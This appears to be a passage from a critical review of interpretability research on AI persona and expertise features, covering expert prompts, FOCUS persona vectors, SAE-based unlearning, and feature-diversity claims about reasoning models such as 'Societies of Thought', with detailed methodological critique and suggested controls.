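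The results for hiring are weaker. No model's hiring rate differed significantly by race or gender. The main text says that the expertise scores nevertheless differed between these groups, but an appendix reports no significant differences in the scores either.

### Does it help to tell a model that it is an expert?

If playing an expert made a model more capable, an expert-role feature would also be evidence about the model's ability. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompts such as "You are an expert in biology" improved the accuracy of nine open-weight models on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and maths. Accuracy improved or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert.

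Irrelevant details had surprisingly large effects. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The researchers counted only the worst of 12 names or six colours, so some of the smaller drops could be chance, but the largest is too big to be.

The field of expertise mattered very little. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one, or from a related field to the right one, added an average of 0.2 points. Each step towards a narrower speciality added 0.8. However, another language model had chosen the specialities after reading each question, and a prompt like "expert in Minoan civilization" reveals the question's topic. Researchers could separate the effect of this hint from the effect of claimed expertise by naming the topic without calling the model an expert.

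*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal expert description and to 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks that a language model scored out of ten, long descriptions raised the average score by 0.60 for science and technology, but expert prompts lowered it by 0.65 for coding. Since the prompt adds no knowledge, Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured format, which the scoring model rates higher.

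The two studies differ on how often expert prompts do harm, perhaps because they used different prompts and tasks. Neither suggests that acting as an expert reliably makes a model more knowledgeable. An expert-role feature could therefore be active throughout a confident, well-organised but wrong answer.

### FOCUS: separating expert personas

Wang, Zhang and Chu (2026), in *FOCUS*, argue that expert personas do help, but only when they are kept apart. A bold financial persona, for example, might make medical answers overconfident. Their method works in three steps:

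1. Compute a persona vector for each of three experts, in finance, law and medicine, and one for experts in general.
2. Remove the general part from each of the three vectors.
3. Fine-tune the model together with a small gating network, which decides how much of each vector to add while the model processes a text.

If *q* is the general vector scaled to length 1 and *v* is the vector for one field, the second step is

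v' = v − (q·v)·q

For example, if *q* is (1, 0, 0) and the medical vector is (3, 4, 1), the result is (0, 4, 1). This step makes each field's vector perpendicular to the general one, but not to the other fields' vectors. A finance vector of (3, 4, −1) would become (0, 4, −1), which still points in a similar direction to the medical one (cosine similarity 0.88). The step therefore removes what the fields share with the general expert, but may leave other things they have in common.

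The researchers tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. These are its results on the professional medicine questions from MMLU:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 77.94% |
| Prompt to act as an expert | 75.36% |
| Steering with the expert vector | 68.01% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.60% |
| FOCUS | 79.04% |
| FOCUS without step 2 | 77.96% |
| FOCUS with the vectors switched off | 77.82% |

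This test has only 272 questions, so FOCUS answered about three more correctly than the original model. Switching the vectors off lowers the number of correct answers by about the same amount. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Steering does much more harm, with 27 fewer correct answers. Across the study's 12 tests, prompting and direct steering each lowered accuracy on eight, raised it on three and left it unchanged on one.

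FOCUS achieved much larger gains in law, but most of them came from fine-tuning. On a test of contract review, the original model scored 58.22%, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 81.05%, and FOCUS reached 83.15%, so fine-tuning alone accounts for about 92% of the gain. The extra two points might come from the expert vectors or from having an additional network to train. Training the same gating network with random vectors would show which, but the study doesn't include this control.

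The gating network mostly selected the medical vector for medical questions, and both the medical and legal vectors for questions about medical ethics. This mainly shows that it can recognise a question's subject, because the first stage of training rewarded it for selecting the vector that matched each question's field.

### Removing knowledge of a subject

Recognising a subject is much easier than answering questions about it, and the two may depend on different parts of a model. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that activations on questions from 14 high-school subjects form separate clusters throughout the layers. It also reports tests that disabled one coordinate of the activations at a time, in which accuracy in each of 57 subjects depended heavily on only a few of the 2,304 coordinates. The clusters show that the model represents a question's subject, but not that it uses this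 information to answer.

A better test of ability is to remove a subject's features and measure what the model can no longer answer. Farrell, Lau and Conmy did this for biology in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), using multiple-choice questions from a test of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For Gemma 2B, this left 172 of 1,273.

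One feature in that model was active on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. With the feature set to zero, the model still answered a related question correctly with more than 99% probability. The researchers then replaced the feature's strength with a negative value wherever it was active. At about −20, the model chose one wrong answer with more than 99% probability. Accuracy on unrelated subjects did not fall even at −30.

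This may not be the precise removal of knowledge it looks like, for two reasons. First, the feature's recorded strengths run from 0 to 10.88, so −20 is far outside its natural range. Second, losing the relevant knowledge should have made the model less confident, but it was as confident in the wrong answer as it had been in the right one, which suggests that the push redirected it.

Farrell and colleagues tested another explanation, that the biology features only detect biology and any strong push then spoils the answer. They used these features to decide when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge than pushing along the biology features' own directions, so those directions mattered. Random directions worked just as well in the older Gemma 2B, so a feature that merely recognises biology text would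 be enough to produce the whole result in that model.

With 10 to 20 features, the method made Gemma 2 2B fail a large share of the biology questions. But it did more damage to unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, than an existing fine-tuning method that removed a similar amount. The researchers did not test ordinary biology separately, so it is unclear whether the loss was limited to hazardous topics or affected biology as a whole. The knowledge remains in the model's weights, since the method changes only the activations.

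Later SAEs have not clearly solved this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores between 0.006 and 0.051 for eleven SAEs on an unlearning benchmark, where higher is better. The same SAEs scored 0.78 to 0.81 on a test of how well a single feature can detect a concept. But they had roughly 1,000 to 2,000 active features per token, so each feature may have carried too little information for its removal to matter.

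Setting features to zero can show that a task depends on them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must infer a pattern from examples in its prompt. Removing nine selected features reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were active with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. These features support a skill rather than knowledge of a subject, but comparing a group of features with matched controls would also suit tests of biology or finance knowledge.

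### Financial terms and financial competence

A feature that is active on "bond", "yield" and "coupon" would probably be equally active on the true statement "when yields rise, bond prices fall" and the false statement "when yields rise, bond prices rise". It would also be active when a beginner asks what a yield is. Its activity shows that the text is about bonds, but not that anyone involved understands them.

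The feature could also be inactive when the model needs to understand bonds. For example, a user might ask how much a buyer should pay today for a friend's promise of £105 in a year, if other equally reliable people now offer a 10% return. The answer is about £95.45 (105 divided by 1.10). The calculation is the same as for pricing a bond, but the question contains none of the usual terms.

Questions like these can help distinguish a vocabulary feature from one that contributes to ability:

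| Test | Vocabulary feature | Ability feature |
|---|---|---|
| Compare questions the model gets right and wrong, with similar wording | Equally active on both | More active when the model is right |
| Ask the same questions in plain words | Inactive | Still active |
| Set it and related features to zero | Accuracy barely changes | Accuracy falls in finance, with either wording, but not in history |
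| Push in a random direction whenever it is active | As harmful as pushing along its own direction | Less harmful than pushing along its own direction |

The test questions should vary in difficulty, because a feature that only detects easy questions would also be more active when the model is right. They should include neighbouring subjects such as accounting and arithmetic, because if removing the features makes the model worse at all division, its wrong answers about bonds are not evidence that the features are specific to finance.

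Amplifying the feature would test whether it can improve performance. The test would use questions the model previously got wrong and a fixed answer format, so that a tidier layout cannot raise the score. Even a real ability feature might fail, since amplifying it cannot supply facts the model never learned. A rise in accuracy on the plain-word questions would be especially good evidence, because financial vocabulary would not help the model work out the £95.45.

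## Do reasoning models activate many personality and expertise features at once?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, often reads like a conversation in which the model proposes a step, objects with "Wait", and tries something else. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason well because they simulate a debate between perspectives with different personalities and expertise, and that this diversity is visible in the models' SAE features.

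Making a model write more conversationally activated more features with personality and expertise labels. But the increase is small compared with the total number of such features, and the wording of the text could explain most of it. Many of the labels are also doubtful.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* came out in January 2026 and later appeared at the conference ICML. Its ICML abstract repeats the claim that reasoning models activate "broader conflict" between personality and expertise features. However, the feature measurements show only how many features are active and how evenly activation is spread across them, not whether any features conflict.

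### A feature for surprise

Kim and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same model that Zhang's group and Courtis and Hu steered, with an SAE of 32,768 features for layer 15. Neuronpedia lists the SAE's training data as general web text. For each feature, Kim's group collected about 50 of the passages that activate it most, and a language model judged which ones were conversational. They kept the features whose passages were mostly conversational and that tend to become active within the first four tokens of a sentence.

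From these they picked feature 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!" and is labelled as relating to surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. About 66% of the passages where it was active were conversational. They chose it because research on human conversation links surprise to a change of perspective.

They tested the feature on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They added the feature's direction to the activation at every token the model generated:

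| Steering strength | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

Positive steering also led to more questions, more changes of approach and about six more checks of a result per trace.

The effect is too large, on too many puzzles, to be chance, but its cause is less clear. In a published example, the unsteered model wrote a short, polished explanation that used numbers that were not in the puzzle, such as 2.5. The steered model began "Okay, so I have this problem", tried many combinations and found that (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. DeepSeek-R1 and models trained on its outputs usually reason in this style, so steering may only have triggered a style the model already had. Trying more combinations helps in Countdown, and the accuracy figures are not adjusted for the length of the trace. Giving the unsteered model the same opening words would show how much of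 the gain comes from the style alone.

The steering was also far from how features normally activate, so the experiment doesn't test natural mediation. Kim and colleagues say they set strengths to twice the highest strength they recorded for a feature. Steering also added feature 30939's direction to every token, while in ordinary text the feature is active on about one token in 6,250.

### The random-feature controls

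Kim and colleagues compared feature 30939 with random features, which most studies of personality features do not do. They steered with 300 random "conversational" features and 300 random "non-conversational" ones, testing each on 16 puzzles. Feature 30939 raised accuracy much more than the typical feature in either group. Accuracy averaged 4.2 percentage points higher with the conversational features than with the non-conversational ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8).

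This is good evidence that the gain does not come from steering in general. The difference between the two groups is harder to interpret, because features in the conversational group, unlike the others, also had to be active near the start of sentences. Changing how sentences begin could make a model start new attempts more often, even if the features have nothing to do with conversation.

Sixteen puzzles are also too few to show how unusual feature 30939 is. If none of the 600 random features had an effect and each puzzle had a 27.1% chance of success, about eight features would still score above 54.8% by luck. Retesting the best random features on all 1,024 puzzles would show whether any of them work as well as feature 30939.

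### How the features were sorted

To find out whether steering also makes the model's internal activity more diverse, Kim and colleagues needed a list of personality and expertise features. They made one from labels:

1. They took each feature's label from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o-mini had written it from the feature's strongest examples.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored each label from 0 to 100 for its relevance to personality traits, and separately for its relevance to specialised knowledge.
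3. With a threshold of 50, this gave 5,455 personality features and 15,436 expertise features.
4. For each reasoning trace, they recorded which of these features were active on each token.

Gemini had only the labels to work from, so any errors in them carry over to the lists. The broad definition of expertise also included "specialized terminology and concepts", so the expertise list contains features that only track a subject.

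### Coverage and entropy

Kim and colleagues measure diversity in two ways. Coverage is the number of features in a category that are active on at least one token of the trace. Entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread over those features. The paper gives the formula for entropy as

H = −Σ a_f·log(a_f)

where a_f is the number of tokens on which feature *f* is active. Shannon entropy, the measure the paper names, uses each feature's share of the total instead:

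H = −Σ p_f·log(p_f), where p_f = a_f / Σ a_f

A small example with three invented personality features shows the difference:

| Trace | Frustration | Curiosity | Caution | Coverage | Entropy from shares | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 tokens | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.64 | −16.6 |
| B | 4 tokens | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.09 | −12.1 |
| A written twice | 16 tokens | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.64 | −47.1 |

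All three traces have the same coverage. Entropy computed from shares is higher for B because its activity is more even, and repeating A does not change it. The printed formula gives negative numbers that depend heavily on length.

The researchers almost certainly used shares rather than raw counts, and the printed formula is probably a slip. They report that steering raised entropy by 0.262 for personality features and 0.096 for expertise features. With raw counts, one extra token for a feature already active on 100 tokens would change the result by about 5.6, so differences of 0.1 or 0.3 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

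Entropy H is easier to picture as an equivalent number of equally active features, *e* raised to the power H. That number is 1.9 for trace A and 3.0 for trace B. If the researchers used natural logarithms, steering increased it by about 30% for personality features and 10% for expertise features.

### How large is the increase?

The changes in coverage, adjusted for trace length and for differences between puzzles, look large until one compares them with the size of the categories:

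| | Personality | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the category | 5,455 | 15,436 |
| Share of all features | 17% | 47% |
| Extra features active with steering | 316 | 391 |
| Extra features as a share of the category | 5.8% | 2.5% |

Together, the two categories contain up to 64% of all the features in the SAE. If 50 features are active on a token and the categories are represented in proportion, that token activates about eight personality features and 24 expertise features. The same would be true of any text, including a shopping list. Finding many features of both kinds active in a reasoning trace is therefore uninformative without a comparison to other texts or other features.

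The most useful comparison would be with the remaining features, which the researchers classed as "other", but they report no results for these. If the personality and expertise categories don't overlap, there are 11,877 other features. If steering activated about 400 more of them, that would match the rate of increase for the two categories combined, and would mean that steering makes activity more varied in general.

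Personality coverage grew faster than expertise coverage relative to category size, which may indicate a more specific effect. But the personality category includes features for informal and emotional language, and steering made the text more informal.

Kim and colleagues also did not measure diversity under random steering; they used their 600 random features only to test accuracy. If steering a feature for, say, cooking terms raised coverage just as much, the increase would have little to do with surprise or conversation.

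### Why length is hard to adjust for

Coverage depends heavily on the length of the trace. Suppose each of the 5,455 personality features has a 0.1% chance of being active on any token. A trace of 100 tokens would then activate about 519 of them at least once, and a trace of 1,000 tokens would activate about 3,449, even if the kind of text were the same.

Kim and colleagues adjust for the logarithm of length, which assumes that coverage rises by the same amount each time length doubles. In the example, coverage instead grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as few unused features remain. If steered traces are usually much longer than unsteered ones, as in the published example, the adjustment could easily be wrong by a few hundred features.

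Entropy is less sensitive to trace length, but estimates from short traces still tend to be too low because short traces miss rare features. Comparing equal numbers of tokens, such as 200 drawn at random from each trace, would avoid most of the problem for both measures.

### Features with two labels

The supplement lists 16 personality features and 16 expertise features that became more active with steering. Two features appear in both lists, with the same activity figures but completely different labels:

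| Feature | Label in the personality list | Label in the expertise list |
|---|---|---|
| 26139 | Social interaction and community engagement | Integers and their properties |
| 14476 | Emotional or sensational themes in stories | Quantities and their units |

The traces are about arithmetic, so the labels in the expertise list are much more plausible here. These features are two of the three that the paper's main text names as examples of increased personality activity. The overlap also means that the two categories together contain somewhat less than 64% of the features.

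The third example, feature 21065, is labeled as relating to informal expressions of confusion or frustration. Its rate of activity rose from 0.027 to 0.134, the largest increase on the personality list. A trace full of "Hmm" and "that's still not 75" could activate such a feature without any change of character.

Other entries are also questionable. The personality list includes a feature for gambling and casinos, whose label scored 75 out of 100 for relevance to personality. On the expertise list, 13 of the 16 labels concern mathematics or quantities, as expected when a model does more arithmetic. Two of the remaining labels are about alternative medicine and automotive engineering. These features were already quite active before steering, with rates of 0.299 and 0.269. It is more likely that their labels are wrong or too narrow than that the model uses knowledge of these fields to do arithmetic.

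### Does steering change the measurement itself?

The researchers added the feature's direction at layer 15 and measured feature activity at the same layer. They don't say whether they measured it before or after the addition, and the order affects what the result means.

If they measured after adding the vector, the vector itself could activate features directly. Suppose a feature's weighted sum is −1 on some token, so the feature is inactive, and the surprise direction adds 0.2 to that sum for each unit of strength. Steering with a strength of 10 raises the sum to −1 + 2 = 1, which could make the feature active. The count of active features would then go up even if the model wrote the same words.

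If they measured the features before adding the vector, this problem disappears, but most of the evidence for an internal change disappears too. The SAE reads the output of layer 15, and a vector added there directly affects only later layers. It can change what the SAE reads only through the words the model writes, so any difference in the measured features would come entirely from the text. The result would show that conversational text activates more personality and expertise features than terse text does, which is much less surprising than the claim about a society inside the model.

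A simple test would be to run all the finished traces through the unsteered model and count the features again. Researchers could then remove words such as "wait", "okay" and "hmm" from the steered traces and repeat the count. These words could greatly affect the count, since Ma and colleagues activated many of the supposed reasoning features they tested just by inserting a few typical words.

In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues ran traces by DeepSeek-R1 and three ordinary models through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R1's traces activated more varied personality and expertise features in Llama than the other models' traces did. The added vector can't explain that result. But the measurements come from Llama processing R1's text, so they describe the text, not what happened inside R1 when it wrote it.

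### Counting voices in the text

Most of the study is about the text of the traces. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count conversational behaviours in each trace, and compared each reasoning model with an ordinary model built on the same base.

After adjusting for length, R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask and answer questions repeatedly, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective repeatedly. For conflict between perspectives, which is central to a debate, the difference was 1.2 points and not statistically significant. QwQ-32B did show more conflict than its counterpart, by 29.3 points.

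Gemini also divided each trace into "perspectives". For each one, it answered a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and described the perspective's expertise. Perspectives in the reasoning models differed more from one another in neuroticism and agreeableness, but less in conscientiousness, than those in the ordinary models. In one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five perspectives, including a "Critical Verifier" with the lowest possible agreeableness score.

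Some of this follows almost inevitably from the instructions to Gemini, which list words such as "wait" and "actually", and a move from calculation to checking, as signs of a new perspective. A model that often checks its work will therefore seem to contain more voices. One of the two agreeableness items is whether the perspective "tends to find fault with others", so a voice that corrects mistakes will tend to look disagreeable. The method is a reasonable way to describe the style of a text, but it can make ordinary error checking look like a difference in personality.

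The researchers tested Gemini on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number, and its estimates of how much their expertise varied correlated at 0.55 with the variation in their biographies. That is a good result for texts with several speakers, but every debate had at least two, so the test doesn't show whether Gemini would find only one voice when a single person thinks aloud. The biographies also contained no personality scores, so the test couldn't check estimates of personality.

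In the study's own statistical model, question answering and positive responses such as agreement were associated with higher accuracy, while perspective shifts and conflicts were associated with slightly lower accuracy. These results don't clearly show that debate helps, but they don't show that it is harmful either, because language models may shift perspective and object more when they are stuck. The same analysis attributes a little over 20% of the reasoning models' advantage to social behaviours, which leaves most of it unexplained.

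### Training on conversations

The training experiments give stronger evidence that the form of the text matters. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown puzzles and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model's output contained more questions and more conflicts between approaches, although neither was rewarded directly.

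Another experiment compared models first fine-tuned on dialogues between invented characters with models first fine-tuned on single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of reward-based training, the dialogue version solved about 38% of puzzles and the single-voice version 28%, though the two eventually reached similar accuracy. The gap was larger in Llama-3.2-3B, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps.

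The dialogues differ from the single-voice solutions in more than the number of speakers. In one published dialogue, a character wrongly rules out a pair of numbers and another corrects the mistake, while the matching single-voice solution goes straight to the answer. The dialogues may therefore help because they teach the model to notice and correct errors. A fairer comparison would use single-voice solutions that make and correct the same mistakes.

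These experiments support the idea that conversational text can help a model learn to reason. They provide no evidence about personality or expertise features, because the researchers did not measure any features during training.

### Is there a society in the model?

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 444*, interprets the results much more strongly than Kim and colleagues do. Clark treats the study as part of a body of evidence that language models are "becoming alive", in the sense that they must simulate other perspectives or minds to solve hard problems. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

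A more basic objection is that a trace may not describe the process that produces the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) collects evidence for this. In one study, replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. In another, 30% to 60% of the steps in traces barely affected the answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted in the essay, compares traces to mumbling to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

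Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that one set of critical results from Apple reflects a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He may be right about current models, but Kim and colleagues also studied older ones. A better defence of their work is that accuracy changed substantially when the style of the traces changed, so the traces probably affect the answers. That evidence would fit equally well if persistence or error checking were what helped.

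At least three explanations fit the evidence:

- **Useful phrases:** The model has learned that writing "Wait" or asking a question tends to lead to better text afterwards.
- **Competing ideas:** The model represents several possible solutions, and comparing them in writing happens to sound like a conversation.
- **Simulated characters:** The model represents distinct characters with lasting traits, and each contributes to the discussion.

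Only the last explanation requires personality features. If it is correct, a critic's features should stay active throughout the critic's contributions, including calculations with no critical words. Removing those features should make the model raise fewer objections without harming its arithmetic. A larger total number of active features is consistent with all three explanations.

### Persona vectors during reasoning

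Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (May 2026), tracked specific directions through a reasoning trace instead of counting features. They computed persona vectors for eight reasoning roles, such as planner, explorer, verifier and "arbiter", which commits to an answer. The roles come from a theory of how people solve mathematical problems, not from the Big Five. At each token, a role's score is the projection of the activation onto that role's vector.

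The researchers call the eight changing scores a polylogue and stress that the term doesn't imply separate agents or voices. On average, the role that interprets the question scored highest at the start of a response, and the arbiter role scored highest at the end.

However, the eight vectors were not very distinct. Herrmann and colleagues calculated how many independent directions the vectors effectively cover. A result of 8 would mean that all directions count equally, and 1 would mean that a single direction dominates. The results ranged from 1.85 to 3.74 across the four models tested. Any supposed conversation between eight roles would therefore mostly consist of changes in two to four quantities.

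They then checked whether the scores matched the text. Another language model assigned a role to each paragraph, and the researchers ranked the eight roles by their scores in that paragraph. A match score of 1 means that the assigned role always ranked first, and 0.5 is what it would get by always ranking second. For comparison, they used a fixed ranking that puts the most common role first every time. They also steered the models towards or away from particular roles in particular paragraphs:

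| Model | Match using persona vectors | Match using fixed ranking | Accuracy without / with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.3% / 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 62.3% / 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | 53.0% / 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 44.4% / 48.8% |

The persona vectors beat the fixed ranking in only two models, and by a small margin. The low score for Qwen, the one model without reasoning training, is especially informative. Its explorer direction stayed active although its text contained almost no exploration. Herrmann and colleagues point out that Qwen could be exploring without this appearing in its text, or the direction could represent something less specific than exploration.

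The scores did help predict whether an answer was correct. In DeepSeek's model, for example, high final-token scores for the progress-monitoring role were associated with wrong answers. But scores from eight random directions predicted correctness about equally well, so the predictive signal can't be attributed to the personas. This result shows why Kim and colleagues' measurements of feature diversity need a random-direction control, which they lack.

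The steering results are also inconclusive. Out of 504 questions, steering led Qwen to answer about four more correctly, DeepSeek's model about 11 more and Llama about 22 more, while Phi-4 answered about 73 fewer correctly. Herrmann and colleagues report no significance tests and did not steer with random directions for comparison. They tuned the layer and strength on a different set of personas, which may partly explain Phi-4's loss.
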